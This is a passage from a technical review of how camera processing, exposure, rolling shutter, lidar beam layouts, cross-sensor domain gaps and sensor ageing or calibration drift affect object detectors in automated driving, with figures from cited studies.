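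Most of the additional errors were missed objects. The group measured this by how much the average precision would rise if the detector had found every object it missed. For the detector Faster R-CNN, the figure grew from 24.7 points with the weakest noise filter to 39.7 with the strongest, and for YOLOv5m it grew from 17.8 to 21. Detection degraded earlier and more severely for small objects than for large ones, which is a problem on the road because objects that appear small are usually far away. The average confidence of the detections rose as the image became blurrier, probably because the objects still detected were the easy ones.

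The gradual decline is reassuring, but the training data may partly explain it. All 14 detectors were trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs from many cameras and therefore many ISPs. Oala and colleagues instead passed the same raw drone images through twelve software ISPs and trained each network to mark cars in images with a single type of processing. The average intersection over union was 71 when training and test images had the same processing, and 65 when they did not. Replacing only the demosaicing method lowered one network's score from 70 to 67 or 66, depending on the replacement. A manufacturer that trains on recordings from one camera with fixed settings is closer to this situation than to that of Molloy and colleagues, though cars look different from a drone than from the road.

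Artificial tests can exaggerate the loss here too, as they did with raindrops. When Oala and colleagues added blur, noise and similar effects to finished images, as a popular robustness test does, the score fell to 49. Testers choose how severe these effects are, so the comparison is little help in judging the true size of the loss. But the two tests also differed in which networks were most robust, so an engineer who relied on the artificial one could have picked the wrong network.

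Training on varied processing helps up to a point. Molloy and colleagues trained one version of Faster R-CNN with default processing and another with a wide range of settings. The version trained on varied settings detected small objects better at every setting tested. Under heavy noise filtering, however, both versions began to fail at the same point and declined at the same rate, because training cannot restore detail that the filter has removed. The training and test images showed the same car park, which probably made the task easier.

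ISP settings can also raise accuracy if engineers choose them for the detector. In *VisionISP*, Wu, Isikdogan and colleagues (2019) inserted adjustable tone-mapping and image-shrinking steps in front of a detector and trained everything together on the KITTI driving images. The mAP rose from 73.5 to 78.2. Even with 16 levels of brightness instead of 256, the system reached 76.2, although its images look unnatural to people. According to Molloy and colleagues, *Hardware-in-the-loop End-to-end Optimization* and Robidoux report improvements in automotive detection of 30 and 33 per cent over ISPs that experts had tuned by hand. A later adjustment for human viewers could undo such gains.

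### Exposure settings on real cameras

Later processing cannot fully correct a poorly chosen exposure. A longer exposure reduces noise but blurs moving objects. At 15 metres a second, a car travels 15 centimetres during a 10-millisecond exposure. The best exposure also depends on the task. Yahiaoui and colleagues note that a headlamp detector may work better with dark images, in which the light from the lamps does not spread, while a detector for objects in shadow may need the rest of the scene to be overexposed.

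Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, tested such choices on a real camera, though not in traffic. To build the ImageNet-ES dataset, they displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed them 202,000 times with different shutter speeds, apertures and gain levels, with the ceiling lamps on or off. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, added ImageNet-ES Diverse, which has 192,000 photographs of printed pictures under six kinds of lighting. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes the prints as the more realistic test of ambient light, since a screen emits its own light.

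Twelve classifiers recognised 90.7 per cent of the original pictures on average. When a camera rephotographed the pictures using automatic exposure, the classifiers recognised 59.8 per cent of those shown on a screen and 34.2 per cent of the prints. Automatic exposure does not explain the whole drop, because photographing a picture a second time and changing the lamps also reduced accuracy.

Comparing different settings for the same picture under the same light is a fairer measure. The 2025 paper proposes a method that photographs each scene up to 27 times with different settings and keeps the photograph that gives the classifier the highest confidence. The averages rose to 85.6 per cent for the screen and 59.8 per cent for the prints. The classifiers were unchanged, so the choice of camera settings accounts for about 26 points in each case.

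The chosen photographs often looked too dark or too bright to people, which again suggests that automatic exposure designed for viewers is a poor guide to what suits a network. The exact figures should not be applied to cars, because the settings included exposures of a quarter of a second, which would be useless in a moving vehicle. Even the fastest version of the method needs 0.16 seconds to take its photographs, during which a car at 15 metres a second travels 2.4 metres. Larger models also lost much less accuracy. With automatic exposure, the largest recognised 62.8 per cent of the prints, compared with 17.6 per cent for a standard ResNet-50.

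### Should models learn from raw images?

One remedy for the harm that a changed ISP can do to a model is to leave the ISP out and train on raw images, an approach related to what Tesla calls "direct photon count". Supporters stress that processing discards information. *FreqAdapt* (2026) argues that errors and losses accumulate with each processing step, and *Spatial-Frequency Aware for Object Detection in RAW Image* (2025) attributes poor results in difficult scenes to such losses. A raw image may have 24 bits per reading, while a processed one has eight per colour, and this difference matters in scenes with very high contrast.

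However, a raw image also preserves the sensor's own characteristics, including its colour filters, black level and number of bits. Liu and colleagues consider the differences between devices substantially larger in raw images than in finished ones, which agrees with the 2019 simulation. They trained detectors on three sets of raw images and then altered the colour of the light, the exposure or the number of bits. In each case, accuracy dropped sharply once the images left the range of the training data. A change in the colour of the light comes from the scene, and an ISP's white balance would normally remove most of it, but without an ISP the full change reaches the model.

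Plain raw images also gave lower scores when training and test images came from the same dataset. The table shows Liu and colleagues' results for one type of detector, as mAP with a required overlap of 50 per cent.

| Dataset | Bits per reading | Plain raw images | Default ISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCALRAW, normal exposure | 12 | 86.6 | 89.6 |
| AODRAW | 14 | 23.0 | 32.4 |
| LOD | 16 | 57.1 | 58.8 |
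| ROD | 24 | 30.4 | 41.8 |

This result is compatible with the argument about information because the scores measure how easily a network learns, not how much information the image contains. The ISP computes its image from the raw one, so the raw image must contain at least as much information. A network with enough capacity and data could learn to imitate the ISP and should then do no worse on raw images. Learning from them is harder because most raw values crowd together near the black level, with a few very large ones far above them.

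Hansen and colleagues isolated this effect by raising every pixel value in a set of small images to a power of up to ten, which crowds the values together but loses no information. Accuracy fell by as much as 3.7 points, even though the training and test images were changed in the same way. They also found that an ISP helps larger networks less, with its average advantage falling from 7.0 points for MobileNets to 2.3 for the much bigger ResNet-101. The comparison by Liu and colleagues may favour the ISP further, because their detectors were pretrained, and pretraining normally uses finished images. On LOD, the raw images did slightly better than the default ISP when the required overlap rose to 75 per cent.

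Recent work mostly seeks a compromise by replacing the ISP with a small trainable stage. The one in *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) has only 3,000 adjustable parameters and processes a 3840 by 2160 pixel image in less than 27 milliseconds. Liu and colleagues use the distribution of brightness in each raw image to choose a tone curve and local colour corrections, so that one network can learn from several sensors. *ILLRAW* (2026) also aims at a universal method for raw images. These designs give up the ISP designed for human viewers but keep its role of making images from different sensors look alike. A vehicle that uses one would still need retraining, or at least retesting, when the sensor changes, because the trainable stage has only learned to correct for the sensors and conditions in its training data.

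### Rolling shutter and lidar sweeps

Timing alters the shape and position of moving objects even if every brightness value is correct. In a camera with a rolling shutter, suppose the readout of all rows takes 30 milliseconds and a car crosses the view at 15 metres a second. Between the first row and the last, it moves

15 m/s × 0.030 s = 0.45 m

But the car rarely fills the whole height of the image. If it fills a fifth of the rows, the sensor reads those rows in 6 milliseconds, and the car moves 0.09 metres in that time. With the nuScenes front camera's 900 rows and focal length, a car 1.5 metres tall fills a fifth of the image height at a distance of 9.5 metres. Its lower edge then appears about 11 pixels further in the direction of travel than its roof, so the car seems to lean by about three degrees. At 50 metres it fills only 34 rows, and the displacement is less than half a pixel.

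The camera's own movement has a similar effect on everything in view. If the vehicle turns at 30 degrees a second, the camera rotates by 0.9 degrees during the readout, and a lamp post as tall as the image appears to lean by 18 pixels. A flash of light shorter than the readout causes a different fault, brightening only some rows. Kühr and colleagues describe attacks that exploit this by shining controlled light at a camera to draw stripes across its images.

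A model can learn to handle a consistent lean from its training images. The shift arises when the timing changes, for example when a new sensor reads out its rows in 10 milliseconds instead of 30, which reduces the lean to a third. The geometry suggests a small effect on ordinary detection, since 0.09 metres is well within even the strictest nuScenes limit of 0.5 metres. Position errors can be larger if software assigns the time of the first row to the whole image. With a 30-millisecond readout, an object in the middle row is then timestamped 15 milliseconds too early, and if it approaches at 30 metres a second, its distance is wrong by 0.45 metres. These figures are calculated from geometry alone. The ISP and exposure experiments above left the readout time unchanged, so they do not measure how much accuracy is lost when it changes.

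A rotating lidar takes longer. At ten turns a second, one sweep lasts 100 milliseconds, and a car at 15 metres a second moves 1.5 metres in that time. Again, a single object is distorted much less. A 4.5-metre car crossing 15 metres away takes up about 17 degrees of the circle, so the beams pass over it in 4.7 milliseconds, while it moves 7 centimetres. It appears 7 centimetres too long if it moves in the direction of the rotation and about as much too short if it moves against it. The exception is a car that lies where one sweep ends and the next begins. The lidar measures its two halves almost 100 milliseconds apart, so they are displaced by up to 1.5 metres within one point cloud.

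Software can correct each point for the vehicle's own movement, which other sensors measure. Correcting for the movement of other road users requires an estimate of their speed. Without one, a car measured at the start of a sweep can be 1.5 metres from its measured position by the end. The nuScenes lidar turns twenty times a second, which halves these errors compared with a lidar that turns ten times a second.

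Timing matters most where a system combines camera and lidar. If the camera takes its picture 50 milliseconds after the lidar measures the crossing car, the car moves 0.75 metres in between, a sixth of its length. At a distance of 15 metres, the laser points land 57 pixels away from the matching parts of the car in the image, even if the calibration is perfect.

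## Why does a detector trained on one lidar lose accuracy on another?

Sweep timing affects only moving objects, but two lidars can return quite different point clouds even for a parked car. Manufacturers choose how many beams a lidar has and where they point, and training fits the detector to those choices.

### Beams and the gaps between them

The average spacing of a lidar's beams depends on the beam count and on the vertical field of view, which is the angle between the highest and lowest beams. Two beams close to horizontal and an angle Δ apart strike an upright surface at distance R with a gap of

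gap = R · tan Δ

*LiDAR Distillation* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2022) lists the beam count and field of view for three public datasets, including one from the robotaxi company Waymo. The last three columns below follow from those figures, assuming evenly spaced beams and a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall, 50 metres away.

| Dataset | Beams | Vertical field of view | Average spacing | Gap at 50 metres | Lines on the pedestrian |
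|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 64 | 20.0° | 0.32° | 0.28 m | 6 or 7 |
| KITTI | 64 | 26.8° | 0.43° | 0.37 m | 4 or 5 |
| nuScenes | 32 | 40.0° | 1.29° | 1.13 m | 1 or 2 |

The nuScenes lidar has half as many beams as the KITTI lidar and spreads them over a larger angle, so the gaps between beams are three times as wide. It also records fewer points per beam in each rotation, an average of 1,084 compared with 1,863. If these points are evenly spaced around the circle, a pedestrian half a metre wide returns about 14 points to the KITTI lidar and about 3 to the nuScenes lidar.

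Many lidars space their beams unevenly. In *MR-LiDAR*, Cui, Cao and colleagues (2026) mounted four lidars in turn beside a campus road and measured where the beams pointed. The 16- and 32-beam devices had even gaps of about 2° and 1°. The 80- and 128-beam devices concentrated their beams just below the horizon, with a median gap of 0.1° but gaps of more than 5° elsewhere. Both pointed 77 beams below the horizon in almost identical directions, and the 128-beam device's 48 extra beams all pointed upwards. On the straight road, these two devices returned nearly the same number of points from a car.

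Cui and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the beams within the angle a target occupies. By this measure, 21 beams of the 80-beam lidar hit a car 40 metres away, compared with 7 if the same beams were evenly spaced. Vödisch, Unal and colleagues (2022) came to a similar conclusion in *End-to-End Optimization of LiDAR Beam Configuration for 3D Object Detection and Localization*. They used a computer search to find the four most useful beams for supporting a stereo-camera car detector, and the result was four neighbouring beams near the horizon.

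Concentrating the beams makes the data sensitive to mounting height. When Cui and colleagues raised the 128-beam lidar from 1.5 to 2.5 metres, the median number of points on a car turning a nearby corner fell from 3,248 to 611, because most of the car now lay below the dense band of beams. At long range on the straight road, the extra metre made hardly any difference. Going from day to night typically changed the point counts by less than 4 per cent. ODD descriptions commonly include the time of day but not the lidar's mounting height.

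Some lidars do not scan in horizontal lines. Solid-state sensors from Livox, for instance, trace curves that are densest in the middle of the view, so a beam count describes them poorly.

### From points to features

A point cloud has no fixed size or order, so most detectors first sort the points into cells. Voxels are small boxes, which Wei and colleagues made 10 by 10 by 15 centimetres for the Waymo data. Pillars are columns that span the full height of the scene. The detector PointPillars passes every point p_i in a pillar through a small network φ and keeps the largest value of each feature k:

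h_k = max_i φ_k(p_i)

The input p_i contains the point's position, its intensity, and its offsets from the centre of the pillar and from the average position of the pillar's points. The values h_k form a top-down map of the scene, and a second network detects objects in this map much as it would in an image.

Suppose four beams hit the back of a car at heights of 0.3, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.4 metres. The pillar's features can then show an upright surface more than a metre tall. If only the beam at 0.7 metres remains, the features could equally come from a low wall. Removing points also tends to lower h_k, because it is a maximum over the points in the pillar, though not always, because the remaining points' offsets from the average change too. The second network therefore receives values from a different range than in training, even where the car is still clearly visible.

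Beam spacing also changes which cells are empty. On a flat road, each downward beam of a spinning lidar traces a ring. For a lidar 1.8 metres above the road, the next ring beyond the one at 20 metres is 1.8 metres further out if the beams are 0.43° apart, and 6.7 metres further out if they are 1.29° apart. A network that combines neighbouring cells responds to these rings as well as to objects. *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* (Rist, Triess and colleagues, 2026) shows examples in which a model mislabels the ground because of an unfamiliar scan pattern.

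Manufacturers also scale intensity differently. One device may record an echo as 0.5 on a scale up to 1, and another may record it as 128 on a scale up to 255. Dividing by each scale's maximum corrects that, but it doesn't correct the mismatch if one device reports received power, which falls with distance, and the other reports a value already adjusted for distance. Wei et al. and Rist et al. left intensity out of their models' input, so their results do not include this effect. Leaving it out may reduce accuracy, since *Into the LidarVerse* (2026), which describes a model that generates lidar data, calls intensity particularly important for semantic segmentation.

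### Lost information and mismatch

A detector can do worse on a new lidar because the new data may contain less information, which would lower any detector's score, or because the detector may be poorly matched to data that is otherwise good enough. We can separate the two effects by training the same model on the new lidar's data and using its score as a retrained baseline. The drop from the old score to the retrained baseline comes from lost information, and the further drop to the score without retraining comes from mismatch.

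Cui and colleagues trained separate detectors for each lidar, so their results show only the effect of lost information. Between 20 and 40 metres, two detectors each found about 90 per cent of the cars with the 128-beam lidar, but only 17 and 5 per cent with the 16-beam one. The test excluded every frame with fewer than 40 points on the target, so even these low figures overstate how well the detectors perform.

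Measuring the effect of a lidar mismatch requires scans of the same scenes from several lidars. *LiDAR-CS Dataset* (Fang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) simulates these by placing computer models of vehicles and people in real scanned streets, then sampling each scene along the beam directions of six lidars, all at a height of two metres. The table gives the mAP of CenterPoint, a common 3D detector, for objects within 70 metres.

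| Trained on | Tested on 64 beams | Tested on 32 beams | Tested on 16 beams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 beams | 78.0 | 41.9 | 27.7 |
| 32 beams | 51.2 | 56.9 | 43.8 |
| 16 beams | 17.4 | 48.7 | 47.6 |

A detector trained on the 64-beam lidar scores 36 points lower on the 32-beam lidar. Retraining would recover 15 of those points, but the other 21 are lost because the 32-beam lidar captures less information. With 16 beams, the detector scores 50 points lower, and retraining would recover 20. Beam count alone is a poor predictor of the loss. A 40-beam lidar with vertical angles similar to those of the 64-beam lidar was almost interchangeable with it, and detectors trained on either scored between 76.9 and 78.0 on both.

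A test on real roads found much less mismatch than the simulation did. For *Understanding the Domain Gap in LiDAR Object Detection Networks* (Richter, Faion and colleagues, 2022), Bosch engineers drove 7,800 kilometres through six European countries with 64- and 32-beam lidars recording simultaneously from the same roof. A detector trained on the 64-beam data scored 25 per cent higher on that data than on the 32-beam data. Retraining improved its score on the 32-beam data by only 6 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for CenterPoint in the simulation.

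Several differences could explain this. In the simulation, the 32-beam lidar had three times the average beam spacing of the 64-beam one, more than halving the beams alone would produce, because it also had a wider field of view. The Bosch car carried more than one lidar of each kind, so many objects returned points to two similar devices, which filled some of the gaps. The detectors and the scoring also differed. The Bosch result is probably the better guide to a modest change between well-equipped vehicles, but it doesn't cover a change to 16 beams. *Bridging LiDAR Gaps*, a semantic segmentation dataset, also has real scenes captured simultaneously by lidars with 128, 64 and 32 beams.

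### Thinning the training data

If the new lidar is sparser, engineers can remove beams from their old recordings and retrain without labelling anything new. Wei and colleagues developed this idea in 2022, when high-resolution lidars were too expensive for many mass-produced robots and vehicles. Their first step is to work out which beam produced each point. They calculate the vertical angle of every point,

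θ = arctan( z / √(x² + y²) )

and group the angles into as many clusters as the lidar has beams. Assuming evenly spaced beams instead would assign some points to the wrong beam and leave short broken lines in the thinned data.

They then keep 16 of Waymo's 64 beams. The nuScenes lidar has 32 beams, but Waymo's field of view is half as large, so matching the beam density takes half as many (32 · 20/40 = 16). They also remove half the points along each remaining beam, since the nuScenes lidar records about half as many points per beam.

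Thinned data contains less information, and a second model helps to make up for this during training. The teacher is a detector trained on the full scans. The student has the same architecture, starts with the teacher's weights and receives the thinned version of each scan. Its training loss is

L = L_gt + λ · L_m

L_gt is the usual penalty for wrong boxes. L_m is the average distance between the student's and the teacher's features in regions that probably contain an object, and its weight, λ, is 1. The student thus learns to produce the teacher's features from fewer points. If the reduction in beams is large, the method proceeds in stages, and the 32-beam student becomes the teacher of the 16-beam one.

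To isolate the effect of the number of beams, Wei and colleagues thinned KITTI scans and tested PointPillars on them. The table shows average precision for cars in KITTI's moderate difficulty category, where a detection counts as correct only if its 3D box overlaps the labelled box by at least 70 per cent.

| Test data | Trained on full scans | Trained on thinned scans | Thinned scans and teacher |
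|---|---|---|---|
| 32 beams | 65.9 | 67.0 | 70.2 |
| 32 beams, half the points per beam | 57.8 | 63.0 | 67.0 |
| 16 beams | 47.5 | 57.8 | 59.9 |
| 16 beams, half the points per beam | 38.8 | 51.2 | 55.2 |

The middle column of scores is a retrained baseline, because training and test scans were thinned in the same way. Mismatch therefore lowers the score by only about 1 point when half the beams remain and about 10 when a quarter remain. This supports the view that the Bosch engineers found little mismatch partly because their two sets of lidars were fairly similar. The teacher adds another 2 to 4 points. A real replacement lidar would also differ in its beam angles and noise, so the benefit on the road could be smaller.

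Fang and colleagues tested a simpler kind of resampling that takes the beam angles into account. It keeps the old lidar's nearest beam to each beam of the new one and discards the rest. With the detector PV-RCNN, this raised the score on the 32-beam lidar from 39.9 to 52.3, compared with 53.5 for the retrained baseline. On the 16-beam lidar, it raised the score from 27.5 to 44.9, compared with a baseline of 46.3. Resampling closed about nine tenths of the gap to the baseline in both cases. It requires a few scans from the new lidar to establish the beam angles, but no labels.

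Adding beams to sparse scans has been less successful. PointPillars scored 65.9 on untreated 32-beam KITTI scans. When Wei and colleagues filled in the missing beams, its score fell to 62.6 with a neural network and 54.6 with simple interpolation, because the added points were noisy and distorted the shapes of objects.

### What public datasets can and cannot show

Much of the research on changing lidars trains on one public dataset and tests on another. In ST3D, a well-known method, a detector labels recordings from the new lidar and then trains on its most confident labels. For a detector trained on Waymo and tested on nuScenes, Wei and colleagues quote an average precision on cars of 17.2 without adaptation and 20.2 with ST3D. Their own method reached 22.9, and the two together reached 24.5.

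The same detector scored 54.0 on Waymo's own data, but here too the sensor does not account for the whole drop to 17.2. According to an earlier study that Wei and colleagues cite, the key difference between datasets is the size of the cars. The nuScenes data is also difficult even for a detector trained on it. PointPillars scored below 26.6 after training from scratch with every nuScenes label, compared with 12.1 after training on Waymo. On the thinned KITTI scans, where only the beams changed, ST3D lowered the score in all four tests, for example from 47.5 to 42.4 with 16 beams. Its gain on nuScenes may therefore have more to do with the cars and streets than with the lidar.

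Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita (2025), in *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection*, reduced the influence of location and labelling differences by using two vehicles in Japan and one set of labelling rules. Their robotaxi had a 128-beam lidar on the roof and 16-beam lidars around it. Their bus had 40- and 64-beam lidars at the front, rear and corners. On bus data, the CenterPoint detector scored an mAP of 53.1 after training on taxi data and 62.0 after training on bus data. With a tenth of the bus training data, the taxi-trained detector reached 61.8.

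Most of the loss was on buses, for which the taxi-trained detector scored 36.4, compared with 86.6 for a detector trained on both sets. On pedestrians, it scored slightly higher than that detector. The taxi-trained detector may have done worse on buses because corner-mounted lidars scan different parts of a long vehicle than a roof lidar does. The study can't separate the effect of the lidars' position from that of their beams, because both changed together.

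### Detectors for many lidars

Training a detector on data from several lidars has had mixed results. Combining data from the Japanese taxi and bus raised the score on both vehicles, from 58.6 to 63.3 on the taxi and from 62.0 to 64.5 on the bus. Combining public datasets often lowers accuracy. Rist and colleagues trained a segmentation model on KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo together. Its mIoU on nuScenes was 65.4, compared with 69.7 for a model trained on nuScenes alone. On Waymo, mIoU fell from 74.7 to 68.9, while on KITTI it rose from 61.1 to 63.6. The taxi and bus also had very different lidars, yet combining their data helped, so differences in place and labelling probably explain part of the harm with public datasets.

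The pooled model was still much better on nuScenes than a model trained only on Waymo, which scored 43.4. Rist and colleagues raised the Waymo-only score to 50.2 by adding a task during training. They merged successive scans into a denser picture of the street, removed the trails of moving objects, and trained the model to predict from a normal scan which places in that picture are solid and which are empty. The task can be dropped after training. It is meant to teach the model the shape of surfaces instead of the pattern of lines on them. Most transfers to and from KITTI became slightly worse, and the group suspects this has more to do with the places recorded than with the lidars.

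*GBlobs* (2025) changes the detector's input. Most lidar detectors receive the absolute coordinates of each point, and the paper argues that they rely too much on where objects usually are and too little on their shape. Moving the lidar changes those coordinates. *GBlobs* instead gives the detector a description of the shape of each small neighbourhood of points. An entry using this method won the contest for unfamiliar lidar positions in *The RoboSense Challenge*, but it used a second detector with ordinary coordinates at long range, where objects often have too few points to form a shape.

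A single model seems to work across different lidars more easily when its task depends less on recognising objects. *UniFlow* (2025) trains models on several datasets to estimate how each point moves between scans, and improves on earlier methods by 5.1 per cent on Waymo and 35.2 per cent on nuScenes. It also works on a type of lidar absent from its training data. *Into the LidarVerse* uses one network to compress and reconstruct scans from 32-, 64- and 128-beam lidars, and training it on all three gave better reconstructions than training a separate network for each. A detector could be built on such a network, though good reconstruction does not guarantee good detection.

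### Old recordings and denser lidars

The three datasets in the first table were recorded with lidars that have 32 or 64 beams. Spinning lidars with 128 beams were on sale by 2022, for up to 60,000 dollars according to Vödisch and colleagues. The Japanese robotaxi uses one. A manufacturer with older recordings may therefore have a detector trained on sparse data and a new lidar that produces denser data.

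A detector can lose accuracy on a lidar with more beams, even though the extra points should make detection easier. In the simulation, CenterPoint trained on 32-beam data scored 56.9 on 32 beams but 51.2 on 64. When trained on 16-beam data, it fell from 47.6 on 16 beams to 17.4 on 64, and its pedestrian score fell from 34.4 to 5.4. On the Bosch car, however, the detector trained on 32-beam data scored 11 per cent higher on 64-beam data. Fang and colleagues conclude that detectors trained on low-resolution data do comparably well on high-resolution data, but their 16-beam results contradict this.

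The collapse may have a geometric cause. At 20 metres, the 64-beam lidar puts about ten lines on a car 1.5 metres tall. The 16-beam lidar, with beams 2° apart, puts that many lines on a car only within about four metres, so the training data contained no car with ten lines at 20 metres. The score of PointRCNN, a detector that works on the points directly instead of sorting them into cells, fell only from 37.5 to 33.4 in the same test. This suggests that cell features cause much of the drop, although PointRCNN also started from a lower score.

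Until engineers have labelled enough recordings from the new lidar, they can thin its scans to match the old training data. This should avoid most of the mismatch, but the detector then gains nothing from the extra beams. The Bosch results suggest that thinning is unnecessary when the increase in density is modest. Engineers could check whether they need it by testing the detector on a small labelled set from the new lidar.

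## What changes over years of service and after repairs?

The same cameras and lidar can produce different data after years in a car, because their parts wear, shift and sometimes need replacing. Laboratories usually study this by repeatedly heating and cooling components rather than waiting for years of driving. Most of these tests measure the signal, such as sharpness or laser power, and only a few run a perception model on the result. No public data seem to track the detection accuracy of the same vehicles over many years.

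### Pixels that stay bright

Hot pixels are the exception, with a long record from cameras that aged naturally. A hot pixel is a permanently damaged sensor element that reads too high even in darkness, and *Image Degradation due to Interacting Adjacent Hot Pixels* attributes the damage to cosmic rays. The false signal is roughly

extra reading = m · (D · t + b)

where t is the exposure time, D is the rate at which the false signal builds up, b is a fixed offset and m is the electronic gain. A car camera's exposures last a few hundredths of a second at most, so D · t stays small. The offset does not shrink with exposure time, though, and Meneses (2021), in *What Creates Noticeable Defects on Digital Imagers?*, describes hot pixels with an offset as the most common kind. They should be most visible at night, when the gain is high.

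Meneses's group at Simon Fraser University in Canada tested more than 30 photographic and phone cameras over 15 years. Hot pixels increase at a nearly constant rate over a camera's life, as Chapman, Thomas and colleagues (2014), in *Improved correction for hot pixels in digital imagers*, report. For CMOS sensors, the type common in phones and cars, Chapman, Thomas and colleagues (2013), in *Empirical formula for rates of hot pixel defects based on pixel size*, fitted the rate with a power law:

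new defects per year per mm² ∝ S^(−3.07) · ISO^0.5

S is the pixel width and ISO is the gain setting. Halving the pixel width multiplies the rate of new defects per square millimetre by 8.4. A sensor with the same number of pixels then has a quarter of the area, so its total number of new defects roughly doubles.

Demosaicing mixes each defect's false value into neighbouring pixels, and JPEG compression spreads it further. Meneses found that two hot pixels within a 5 × 5 pixel square spread the damage widely, and that such pairs occur surprisingly early. They occur early because, as in the birthday problem, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of defects. On a 1600 × 900 pixel sensor, about 160 randomly placed hot pixels give an even chance of at least one such pair. If a hot pixel's location is known, the camera can hide it by averaging its four neighbours.

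Meneses tested whether people notice the damage, but not how it affects detectors. Alfuqara (2024) aged an automotive image sensor with thermal shocks and measured detection confidence afterwards, in the master's thesis *Development of a method to predict image sensor remaining useful lifetime*. The effect was minimal, and minor compared with that of rain and fog. This is mildly reassuring, but thermal shocks do not reproduce damage from cosmic rays, so the effect of naturally accumulated hot pixels on a driving model remains unmeasured.

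### Lost focus, scratches and new glass

In *Evaluating optical performance degradation of automotive cameras under accelerated aging*, Pandey (2026) reports on six series-production cameras after 2,000 temperature cycles, equivalent to 80 per cent of their intended life. The test measured how much contrast the cameras retained in a fine pattern of 60 pairs of light and dark lines per millimetre on the sensor. Sharpness rose during the first 250 cycles and then slowly declined, but all six cameras retained more than half the contrast at the end. A change in which colours focused best suggested that the sensor had moved towards the lens.

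Kühn and Pandey report that vibration had a negligible effect on this movement compared with temperature cycling. Heat also has an immediate effect. In *Evaluation of thermally induced change in sharpness of automotive cameras*, Pandey, Unruh and colleagues heated ten lenses from room temperature to 85°C, and the same kind of contrast measure changed by about 10 per cent.

If the sensor is a distance d out of focus, each point in the scene becomes a disc of width d/N, where N is the lens's F-number. The lens in the dirt example has a focal length of 4.5 millimetres and an F-number of 1.4, so a shift of 10 micrometres produces a disc 7 micrometres wide, and a shift of 50 micrometres produces a disc 36 micrometres wide. A pedestrian half a metre wide and 50 metres away has an image 45 micrometres wide, so the larger shift would blur most of the outline.

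Pandey, Kühn and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect of age-induced defocus on object detection performance*, measured how defocus affects detectors, using a modified car camera rather than an aged one. Its sensor could move up to 30 micrometres one way and 50 the other. They photographed people, bicycles and cars from 2 to 100 metres away. The detectors performed well up to 40 metres. At 60 metres they were acceptable only with slight defocus, and beyond that recall fell below 50 per cent. Precision stayed close to 100 per cent for several models, so their extra errors were almost all missed objects.

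At 100 metres the models found one object at most, so distance probably accounts for part of the long-range loss. Molloy, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of the Impact of Lens Blur on Safety-Critical Automotive Object Detection*, also found that blur affects small objects more than large ones and that some detectors tolerate it better than others. Since the six aged cameras stayed fairly sharp, normal ageing may have little effect on detection at short range. Ageing is more of a concern for small, distant objects, or if a camera ages much worse than those six.

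Scratches and clouding on a lens cover cause flare, so they should do the most harm in low sun or facing headlights. A project for the US road-safety agency NHTSA reproduced permanent and semi-permanent degradation of cameras, radars and lidars and tested the sensors on stationary targets. These tests show which faults affect a sensor most, but not what share of pedestrians a driving model would miss after years of wear. *Impact of Blemish Artefacts on Object Detection Models in Autonomous Driving* (Augustine, Schwab and colleagues, 2023) did study detectors, but the blemishes came from camera-module manufacturing rather than wear.

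Replacing a windscreen removes old scratches but may blur the image in a different way. *Windscreen Optical Quality for AI Algorithms* shows that the two measurements the car industry currently uses cannot establish the sharpness of a windscreen on its own. A replacement could therefore pass both and still change the image. Comparing a detector's accuracy before and after replacement would measure the effect on detection, but no such study appears to be public.

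### Weaker lasers and worn lidar covers

Lasers lose power as they age. *Degradation Prediction of Semiconductor Lasers using Conditional Variational Autoencoder* (2022) used tests in which small semiconductor lasers ran for up to 15,000 hours at high temperature.

*Degradation Prediction of Semiconductor Lasers using Conditional Variational Autoencoder* defines failure as a loss of more than 20 per cent of a laser's initial output. Two of 27 lasers failed at 70°C and 15 milliamperes, and 2 of 29 failed at 90°C and 10 milliamperes, but 18 of 23 failed at 90°C and 15 milliamperes. Heat and high current together caused far more failures than either alone.

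A lidar whose laser has lost 20 per cent of its power has about 11 per cent less reach in clear air. A worn cover has a similar effect, but the light usually crosses it twice. If the cover lets through 90 per cent of the light each way, 81 per cent of the power remains and the reach shrinks by 10 per cent. Echoes from dark, distant or steeply angled surfaces disappear first. Removing whole beams from a scan, as in the experiments on beam count, therefore imitates an ageing laser poorly.

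These figures describe the signal, and the ageing test used lasers that were not part of car lidars. Kettelgerdes (2023) describes a test bench for complete lidars that records laser power, beam shape, dead pixels and intrinsic calibration during temperature cycling. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a catalogue of sensor faults, adds timing circuits that drop frames as they age and connectors that vibration loosens. None of this work measures how much accuracy a detector loses as its lidar ages.

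### How calibration drifts

Calibration drift is a growing gap between a sensor's true geometry and its stored calibration values. Moravec and Šára (2024), in *Online Camera-LiDAR Calibration Monitoring and Rotational Drift Tracking*, attribute movement between sensors to forces during driving, thermal expansion and minor accidents. Narayanan, Sai and colleagues (2026), in *MambaFusion*, add vibration and stress in the mountings.

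Replacing a windscreen can degrade camera perception for several reasons at once. The mechanic may have to detach the camera, the new bracket may sit at a slightly different angle, and the new glass bends light differently. Workshops commonly recalibrate the camera afterwards, so the main danger is that they skip this step or do it badly.

If one end of a 10-centimetre bracket moves sideways by only 0.9 millimetres, the bracket turns by half a degree. A knock or a loose screw could move a metal bracket that far, but heat alone rarely would, since 10 centimetres of aluminium lengthen by about 0.1 millimetres when they warm by 50 degrees.

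Temperature also changes the intrinsic calibration. Kettelgerdes and Böhm measured this in a time-of-flight camera, which measures distance with its own light, and found that the calibration figures could partly predict the loss of sharpness. The effect on distance estimates is probably small. If the sensor behind a 4.5-millimetre lens moves by 20 micrometres, the image scale changes by 0.4 per cent, which would change the estimated distance to an object 100 metres away by about 0.4 metres.

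### What half a degree does

A sideways rotation of the camera by an angle α displaces an object at range R by

d = R · tan α

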